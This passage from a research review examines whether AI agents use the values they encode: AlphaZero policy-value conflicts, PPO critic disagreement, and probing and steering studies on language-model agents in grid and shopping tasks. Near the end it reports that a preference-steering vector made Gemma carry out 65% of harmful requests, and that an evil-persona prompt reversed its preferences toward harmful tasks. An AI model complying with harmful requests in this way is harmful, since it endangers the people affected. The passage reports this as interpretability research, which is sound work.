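where z is the result of the game, π holds the search's move probabilities, and the last term penalises large weights. The formula rewards accurate values and accurate move probabilities separately, and nothing in it requires them to be consistent.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the researchers could check the network's predictions against the result of perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played optimally, but when they tested its value head on every legal position, they found a cluster of squared errors above 3.5. The maximum is 4, the error for predicting a certain loss in a won position. In some positions, the policy head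 favoured a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same pattern in Connect Four. The rarer positions there were easier for a conventional solver, so their difficulty does not explain the errors, and lack of experience is the more likely cause.

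In the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues looked for errors by making AlphaZero play its least-favoured move at every turn. Across 100,000 games, they collected endgame positions where the value's squared error was above 1. They found 10,241 on the 4×4 board, with an average error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. These averages do not show how common bad predictions are, because the researchers kept only positions with large errors and reached them through deliberately bad play.

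Search can hide such errors because it averages the values of the positions it explores beyond each move, so one bad prediction need not change the choice. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which contains a longer version of the study, reports that AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe considerably worse when it sampled moves directly from the policy head. However, search does not always correct the errors. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a strong Connect Four agent repeatedly abandoned winning lines.

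AlphaZero's policy and value heads can conflict even though the value head helps choose the moves. Neumann and Gros point out that AlphaZero, unlike a PPO agent, would play almost at random if someone replaced its value estimates with random numbers. The conflict shows only that the policy head's probabilities don't reliably indicate what the value head predicts.

### What the misalignment score measures

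Grupen and colleagues measure disagreement by turning the values into a second policy. If move a leads from position s to position s′ₐ, and v is the predicted result for the player making the move, then

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\Vert\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}.$$

The score is 0 when the two policies are identical and rises the more they differ. π_p is the policy produced by the search, not the policy head's raw output. The search already uses the value head, so the score does not directly compare the policy head with the value head.

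A larger problem is that the score can be high when nothing is in conflict. Suppose one move wins (+1), two lose (−1), the value head gets all three right, and the policy is certain to choose the win. The value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of only

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 2e^{-1}} \approx 0.79,$$

so the score is −log 0.79, or about 0.24. Values between −1 and 1 can never make one move more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another, so π_v stays hesitant even when the value head is completely sure. The score also depends on how many moves are available:

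| Values of the available moves | Move the policy is certain to choose | Score | Do the policy and values conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One +1, two −1 | The +1 | 0.24 | No |
| One +1, six −1 | The +1 | 0.59 | No |
| Four +1 | Any one of them | 1.39 | No |
| Two +1, one −1 | The −1 | 2.76 | Yes |

Grupen and colleagues report average scores of 1.41 on the 4×4 board and 0.975 in Connect Four for the positions found through bad play. Some of these positions probably contain conflicts, but we cannot determine how many from the averages.

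The score can also miss the kind of conflict seen in tic-tac-toe, because π_v depends only on the differences between values. Values of −0.1, −0.9 and −0.9 predict a loss after every move, while values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 predict a win, but both sets favour the same move and give the same π_v. A network that picks a winning move while predicting a loss is inconsistent, but its values may still rank the moves correctly.

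A more direct measure would be how much value the policy gives up, according to the value head, by choosing its favourite move a*:

$$\max_b v(s'_b) - v(s'_{a^*}).$$

This is 0 in the first three rows of the table and 2 in the last. Computing it still requires running the network on each resulting position, as in the comparison for Leela Chess Zero, so it would not show that the policy had those values available when it chose.

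Grupen and colleagues reduced the conflict by sometimes using π_v to select moves during training, and by adding rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions that the value head evaluated inconsistently. On the 4×4 board, the clearer improvement was in the average value error, which fell from 2.63 to 1.20. The average score fell from 1.41 to 0.327.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Starting the tic-tac-toe training games from random positions almost eliminated large value errors but produced a higher misalignment score than ordinary training. Grupen and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The way the score treats ties could also explain the result. An accurate value head gives equally good moves the same value, and the score rises if the search settles on one of them.

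### Four causes of disagreement

When a critic and a policy favour different actions, researchers first need to find out which action is better. They can do this by running repeated continuations after each action and averaging the returns. Even a perfect critic will disagree with a policy that makes mistakes, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the critic is wrong.

*Estimation error* is the simplest cause of disagreement. *VinePPO* (2024) trained a language model with PPO and checked its critic against the average outcomes of repeated continuations. For most of training, the critic ranked possible next reasoning steps little better than chance. Its errors were larger later in the reasoning, where the text was more varied.

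An inaccurate critic can still agree with its policy, because the policy may learn from the critic's error. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), a PPO agent had to navigate four connected rooms. About 50 rounds into training, the critic overestimated the value of squares along the left wall. Ten rounds later, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, which the best route passes through.

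A critic can predict returns well and still disagree with its policy when *its value describes the state but not the action*. Cosmos Policy's value head had this weakness, and a PPO critic can have it too. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO to act as a broker in a trading game with a known best strategy. The critic accounted for about 93% of the variance in returns. In each of 120 states, they then compared two trading speeds, one slightly above the policy's choice and one slightly below. Combining the critic's estimates with the immediate reward identified the better speed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

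The test was demanding because the two speeds being compared lead to almost identical next states. An episode has 5,000 steps, so even a difference of 20 units in trading speed changes the broker's holdings by only 0.004 units in one step. In 49 of the 120 comparisons, the simulations did not show which speed was better, but excluding those did not improve the result, which was 49.3%.

Poor ranking may also not be the only reason the policy traded badly. Wong and Campajola tried reward shaping in which the expected reward at each step directly penalised distance from the best action, but it did not reliably help.

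A policy and its critic can rely on different features because of different inductive biases, especially since they predict different things. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. If three parts remain and each correct decision earns 1 point, the value under perfect play is 3 whether the current part is good or defective. Features that held only the value would therefore be ideal for the critic but useless for deciding whether to accept the part.

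Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents whose policy and critic had separate networks with agents that shared one, on a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. The separate critic's features held 48% less information about which action the agent had taken than the shared network's features did, while the separate policy's held 23% more. The policy's features also held 37% more information about value, although they weren't trained with a value loss.

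The likely reason is that the critic affected which actions the policy learned, and so which situations it encountered. Those situations contained more information about value, and the policy's features kept about the same proportion of it as before. A readout on such a policy could therefore become more accurate without the policy getting better at extracting that information.

*Distribution shift* puts the policy and critic in situations where training gave them no reason to agree, as the permeable wall did. The following observations help to tell the causes apart:

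| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The critic's predictions miss the average return even in states that were common in training, and more training of the critic reduces the disagreement |
| A value that describes the state but not the action | The predictions match average returns across states, but the critic ranks actions from the same state poorly |
| Different inductive biases | The policy and critic both do well in training but respond to different features when researchers vary them one at a time, and the same difference appears with new random seeds |
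| Distribution shift | The disagreement appears mainly in rare or new situations, and adding those situations to training reduces it |

A disagreement between a critic and its policy can have more than one cause. In CoinRun, the permeable wall created a new situation, but it does not explain why the policy kept moving right while the critic's value peaked at the wall. That depends on what each had learned to rely on. In AlphaZero, rare positions seem to be the main source of the value errors, since training from random positions removed most of the large errors.

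### Agreement during training

Before anyone moved the coin or changed the wall, the CoinRun policy and critic would have appeared to agree. The agent moved right, and the value was highest at the right-hand end. A policy that sought the coin, one that sought the wall and one that simply headed right would all have behaved in nearly the same way. Bayes' rule shows why more training episodes would not have helped. Each observation of agreement multiplies the odds that the policy shares the critic's standard by

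$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the policy shares the critic's standard})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the policy only heads right})}.$$

On the training levels, a policy that shares the critic's standard and one that only heads right would each produce the observed behavior with probability close to 1, so even many episodes barely change the odds between them. At the permeable wall, the first should stop and the second should continue, so 114 cases there are more informative than thousands of ordinary levels.

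PPO also makes the critic and policy likely to agree, because the critic's estimates shape the policy during training, whether or not the policy evaluates anything when it acts. Even if the CoinRun agent had stopped at the permeable wall, deleting its critic would not have changed that behavior.

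## Language-model agents that encode the better action and choose the worse

The CoinRun critic gave values to states, but an agent has to choose between actions. Luo and colleagues fitted readouts of action value to frozen language-model agents built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In many decisions, the readout ranked the better action first but the model chose a worse one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of actions without reliably using it.

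### A grid and a shop

In the first task, the model moves through a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but each prompt lists everything it has observed so far. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 24 steps. Across 1,400 maps, Qwen 7B succeeded 12.6% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 54.6% and Qwen 32B 58.1%. Qwen 7B alternated between the same two actions at some point in 81% of its attempts.

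The value of a move is minus the number of steps that would then remain:

$$V(s,a) = -d_{M(s)}(s_a, g).$$

Here s_a is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on M(s), the map as observed so far, with unseen cells counted as free. In an example from the paper, the model stands at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and an obstacle blocks the cell directly above the model. Going left or right leaves 4 steps, and going down leaves 6. The baseline was Manhattan distance, which ignores obstacles and gives 4 for all three moves. A linear readout predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the prompt's last token.

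The second task is WebShop, a simulated shopping website. The model searches and clicks for up to 15 steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the instruction. The larger Qwen model earned a lower average reward than the smaller one (0.293 against 0.509), partly because it bought something in only 51.5% of episodes. The researchers studied pages where the model's preferred action was to click a product but where it sometimes chose a different product when they sampled its actions. They fitted a linear classifier to predict which of two products had the higher value, as estimated from the model's own continuations. The classifier used the activations at each product's code in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

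### Right readout, wrong choice

The table shows how often the readout and the model's top choice were correct:

| Task and model | Both right | Only the readout right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
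| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

These results show that the readout does not merely detect the model's upcoming choice. Such a readout would be wrong whenever the model was, but in the grid the readout was right in nearly all the cases where the model chose wrongly.

The amount by which the second column exceeds the third, which Luo and colleagues emphasise, always equals the readout's accuracy minus the model's. For Qwen 7B in the grid, the difference is 58.3 − 1.8 = 56.5 points, and the readout was right 97.9% of the time compared with 41.4% for the model. A route-planning program given the same map would produce an even larger gap, but that would not show that the model contained the program's evaluation. The evidence that the model holds this information comes from the readout's use of the model's activations,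 not from the size of the gap.

The WebShop figures are stronger evidence about whether the models use the value. If each comparison involves two products, as the pairwise classifier implies, the model and the readout agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. On that assumption, they agreed 47.8% of the time for Qwen 7B, 47.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 50.7% for Qwen 32B, where coin flips would give 50%. Which product the readout scored higher would therefore not help predict the model's choice on these pages. We would expect this if the model did not choose by this value. However, the pages are not typical, because the researchers selected those on which the model's choices varied.

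### How much of the value did the probe compute?

For the grid, Luo and colleagues trained other linear probes to label each of the 25 cells as free, blocked or unseen, and these got the whole map right in 72% to 80% of states. That is unsurprising, since the prompt spells out the map, but it means the value probe might be doing the evaluation itself by combining a stored map with the position of the goal.

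A linear probe can't compute all of this from a plain list of cells. Suppose the model has to get from one corner of a 2 by 2 block to the opposite corner. It can do this in 2 steps through either of the other two cells. Blocking one of those cells leaves the distance at 2, but blocking both can raise it to 6. A weighted sum that adds a fixed amount for each blocked cell, and gives 2 when neither or only one is blocked, must also give 2 when both are blocked. To get such cases right, a linear probe needs features in which the network has already combined the obstacles.

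The paper's appendices provide some evidence of this. A linear readout predicted the distance to the goal from every cell of the grid, and it was more accurate in the middle and later layers. It also did much better than Manhattan distance on cells where known obstacles force a detour. This supports the view that the network computes something about routes, though distances from all 25 cells look more like a map of the grid than an evaluation of four moves.

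Manhattan distance is a weak baseline here because it doesn't account for obstacles. A better baseline would give the same linear head the map, the model's position, the goal and the four Manhattan distances. The readout's improvement over that baseline would show how much of the route calculation the network had done. In WebShop, the baseline scored products by how many distinctive words they shared with the instruction, and it was already strong. The reward depends on how well the product matches the instruction, so a readout of that match would be hard to distinguish from a readout of value.

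### Whose standard of value

The model may also have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers measured. This objection is fairly weak for the grid, because the prompt tells the model to reach the target in as few steps as possible, which is close to the researchers' definition of value. The main difference is that the researchers count unseen cells as free, while the prompt says that unknown "does not mean free". A cautious model might therefore choose a longer route through cells it has already seen.

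However, caution cannot explain why the model goes back and forth. On a fixed map, every legal move takes the model one step closer to the goal or one step further away. If it goes left and then right without learning anything new, it has wasted two steps whichever route it prefers. Many of Qwen 7B's errors in the grid are probably errors by any reasonable standard.

The objection is stronger in WebShop, where the value of a click is the average reward the model goes on to earn, mistakes included. But the system prompt tells the model to click the product that best matches the instruction. Suppose product A matches perfectly but comes in several sizes, and the model often makes mistakes when choosing one, so clicking A earns an average reward of 0.4. Product B is a worse match but has no options to select, so clicking it earns 0.6. A model that clicks A is following its instructions, yet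 the study counts this as the wrong choice. Scoring the same pairs by the reward for buying each product with the correct options would show how often this happens.

### Steering with natural differences

To test whether value affects the choice, Luo and colleagues edited the activations to favour the action that the readout ranked higher. They measured how the difference in log-probability between the two actions changed as they strengthened the edit.

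The researchers first steered along the readout direction. In the grid, this meant making the smallest change to the activations that would shift the four predicted distances by the requested amounts. Steering this way hardly changed the model's preferences at any layer, partly because the smallest edit that changes a readout can be far smaller than the differences that occur naturally. When they made the edit as large as the one in their alternative method, it shifted preferences towards the better action at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

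The alternative, which they call Natural Value Transport, starts from how activations differ when values differ. For each training pair i, let Δv be the difference in value and Δh the difference in activations. The method fits a matrix B that predicts the second from the first:

$$B = \arg\min_{B} \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

The weights w_i balance the training pairs, and λ penalises large entries in B. Adding Bδv to the activations is meant to change the value by δv. In WebShop, each pair is two products on the same page. In the grid, each pair is two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked, and Δv is the resulting change in the readout's predicted distances.

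These edits shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. Two control edits had the same length. One pointed in a random direction. The other broke the link between values and activations, by mismatching the training pairs in the grid and by scrambling the coordinates of the fitted vector in WebShop. Neither reproduced the pattern, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its length.

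### What the edit moves

The controls do not show that the edit works by changing value. When value is a single number and λ is 0, the formula reduces to

$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta h_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i^2},$$

so the edit moves every feature in proportion to how strongly it varies with value. A readout does nearly the opposite, since it can give no weight to a feature that adds nothing to the prediction.

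The two-feature policy from earlier, which acts on h₁ and ignores the true value h₂, illustrates the problem. If both features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, steering along the unpenalised readout, (0, 1), never changes the action. Steering along the transport direction, (0.5, 1), also moves h₁, so a strong enough edit does change the action. The language models showed roughly the same pattern, which can therefore appear in a policy that makes no use of value. The shuffled control would not reveal the problem, because mismatching the pairs destroys the links with both h₁ and h₂.

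In the grid, the content most likely to be correlated with value is the map. The training pairs come from marking a cell as blocked, so an edit that makes "up" look worse may simply make the model act as if it had seen an obstacle above it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt this way may alter more than value, and none of their controls separates a change in value from a change in the map. They could check by running their existing map probe on the edited activations to see whether an obstacle appears. They could also fit the same kind of edit to obstacles that leave every distance unchanged, which they excluded from training, and see whether that edit redirects the model too.

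The map cannot explain the WebShop results, which involve no obstacles. But better products also differ from worse ones in other ways, such as how many words they share with the instruction and perhaps how high they appear in the search results. An edit fitted to the difference between better and worse products would also capture these other differences.

The edits were also unnaturally large, though their direction may be natural. Two legal moves in the grid can differ by at most 2 steps, because each changes the distance by exactly one. An edit at strength 1 is meant to change the difference between two moves by 1 step. The runs with the Qwen models used a strength of 12.5, which corresponds to a change of about six times the largest difference that can occur.

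### Better outcomes from a sensor and a lever

Luo and colleagues then combined the two parts. During each episode, the readout identified the better action and a transport edit pushed the model towards it:

| Task and model | Episodes | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
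| Grid, Qwen 32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The outcome measure is the success rate in the grid and the average reward in WebShop. All six results improved, but with only 100 maps, the smaller gains in the grid are uncertain. If we treat the runs as independent, the grid gains are about 2.8 standard errors for Qwen 7B, 0.9 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.3 for Qwen 32B. Using the same maps in both conditions may have made the comparisons somewhat more precise.

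In the grid, the system also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the edge with the highest-scoring legal move. If the readout supplied that score and only the steered runs had this correction, some of the gain came from replacing the model's moves rather than steering the model. The outcome comparison included no runs with shuffled or random edits.

As with the selectors for robot policies, even a clean gain would be weak evidence about how the original model decides. But the gains show that the activations contained information good enough to improve behaviour, which supports the diagnosis that missing information was not the main cause of many errors.

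The claim that value is "represented but not used" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The near-chance agreement in WebShop and the weak effect of the smallest readout edits both support the claim. But larger readout edits influenced preferences at some layers, which suggests that value, or something that overlaps with it, has some effect. Value might also influence the model but be outweighed by another tendency, such as repeating a recent move, just as a preference for safe play sometimes outweighed look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero. If so, the model should be less confident in its wrong moves when the readout scores another move much higher. Luo and colleagues could test this with their existing data.

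### Readable properties that failed to steer

Two other studies tested properties that should affect an agent's choices, though neither property is value in the strict sense. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) builds on a finding that human gamblers tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still win back, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett looked for the distinction between paper and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the model's average activations on prompts about paper outcomes from its average on prompts about settled ones. The resulting direction at layer 18 ordered 91% of 756 new pairs correctly, and 81% of the 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

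Steering along this direction had almost no effect on those choices. The median change was zero at every strength, both for the wager (1 to 1,000 Swiss francs) and for a risk rating (1 to 5). Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and pushing equally hard towards "paper" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled risk-taking, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

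The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was paper or settled, a question that depends directly on the property. A strong push towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. The edit may therefore have been too weak or in the wrong place to change even the model's answers about the property. Also, in the pooled, unedited answers of 25 models, settled losses led to higher wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. If Gemma doesn't share the human tendency, there is no reason to expect this direction to produce it.

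In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) wrote pairs of prompts to bring out or suppress five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, then trained a linear probe for each trait on sparse-autoencoder features. At the same layer, the probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks were about equally accurate (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), and their directions were almost perpendicular. Yap converted each probe into a steering vector and tested it in 50 scenarios where the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help.

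At the highest strength tested, the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls per scenario, not counting requests for help, from 0.3 to 4.0. The risk vector never raised this number and mostly made the model stop using tools altogether. Yap calls the risk vector "causally inert".

That conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Yap also scored risk-taking as the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files. On that measure the risk vector had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.39 reported for the tool-use vector on the number of tool calls. The 0.40 would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it is little evidence of a clean contrast between the two vectors. The risk vector also had a large effect, 1.29 standard deviations, on a measure of autonomy. That measure counts any run in which the model never asks for help, even if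 it does nothing. The persistence vector had exactly the same effect, so both vectors may have just disrupted the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether they did.

In Yap's clearest result, adding the autonomy vector at every token raised the number of other tool calls by 1.01 standard deviations, while adding it only as the model wrote its response raised the number by 0.02. An edit made after the model has processed its options may come too late to affect the choice. This may be another reason for the null result in Gemma, where the edit applied only to the latest token.

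### Coordinates that reasoning depends on

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictions stayed about as good when they kept only the activation coordinates with the largest weights in this network, less than 1% of the total. They call these coordinates value neurons.

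Before the model begins to answer, these coordinates predict success only modestly. Across four models and two benchmarks, their AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For one of the models, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

Setting the top 1% of these coordinates to zero in a single layer cut one Qwen model's accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall after editing one of the layers. It hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the coordinates are specifically related to reward.

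The contrast could instead come from the length of the answers. If an edit gives each reasoning step a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 70-step solution stays intact with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.5, while a one-step answer stays intact 99% of the time. Damage to general processing could therefore reduce accuracy on mathematics far more than on recall. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on other samples might select different ones.

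A deeper limitation is that the experiment measures whether the model can still solve problems, not whether it chooses between options by their value. The prediction is made before the model starts to answer, so it is the same for every possible answer, as was the readout that Choi and colleagues used in place of a critic. A more direct test would raise the estimate for one reasoning step, lower it for another, and check which step the model takes. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work.

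### A direction that changes choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an evaluative readout can control a language model's choices, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a short story, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they calculated a score for each of 6,000 tasks, with higher scores for tasks the model chose more often. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's activations when it saw a task on its own. The predictions had a correlation with the scores of 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training. A probe on features from a separate text-embedding model did worse in both tests.

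To steer the model's choice, they added the probe's weight vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. As they varied the strength, the probability that the model chose the first task went from about 0.01 to 0.99. Even the largest edit was only 6% of the average length of the activations. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

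This nearly meets the definition of use, because the edit changes how two options compare and the choice changes as the readout predicts. The probe's training data also never included two tasks together, so the probe could not have learned to detect a choice already under way.

Other tests suggest that the readout follows the model's current preferences and not just fixed properties of the task. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence description of a character and changed one sentence about the character's interests. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the predicted score changed most for the task, out of 50, that matched the new interest. When they told the model to play an evil character and complete harmful and harmless requests, the readout went from scoring the harmless requests higher to scoring the harmful ones higher, while the text-embedding probe showed no such reversal. The readout's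 reversal was clean only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading after the response.

Alternatively, the vector might make a task more noticeable, or make the model more willing to comply with it. When Gilg and colleagues added it to every token, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose from 0% to 65%. The model is probably not just obeying the character description, because steering could make the evil character choose helpful tasks. But the researchers accept that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instructions or on how noticeable a task is. Asking the model which task it would *least* like to do could help separate these explanations. Adding the vector to a task should make the model name that task less often if the vector carries preference, but more often if it only makes the task more noticeable.

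The result doesn't contradict the weak steering Luo and colleagues found, since the two readouts were fitted to different labels. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs to the model's own choices, so it should point towards whatever produces those choices. The grid and WebShop readouts were fitted to how well actions turn out, and the models often didn't choose the better action. A model also doesn't necessarily do well at the tasks it tends to choose. One could compare the two kinds of label directly by fitting one readout to the model's clicks and another to the rewards on the same WebShop pages, then steering along each.

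The success in Gemma also depended on details of the method. An earlier account of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported that steering had only a weak effect. In the later experiments, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26 and was strongest at layer 23, although the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32.

In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe was even more accurate, with a correlation of 0.95, but steering changed the probability of choosing a task by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This is an example of a readout that predicts well but does not steer, though it comes from a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks and six layers. The layers where steering worked in Gemma lie between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network. The pilot tested layers in Qwen at 25%, 50% and beyond, so if the two models are organised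 similarly, it skipped the layers where steering was most likely to work.
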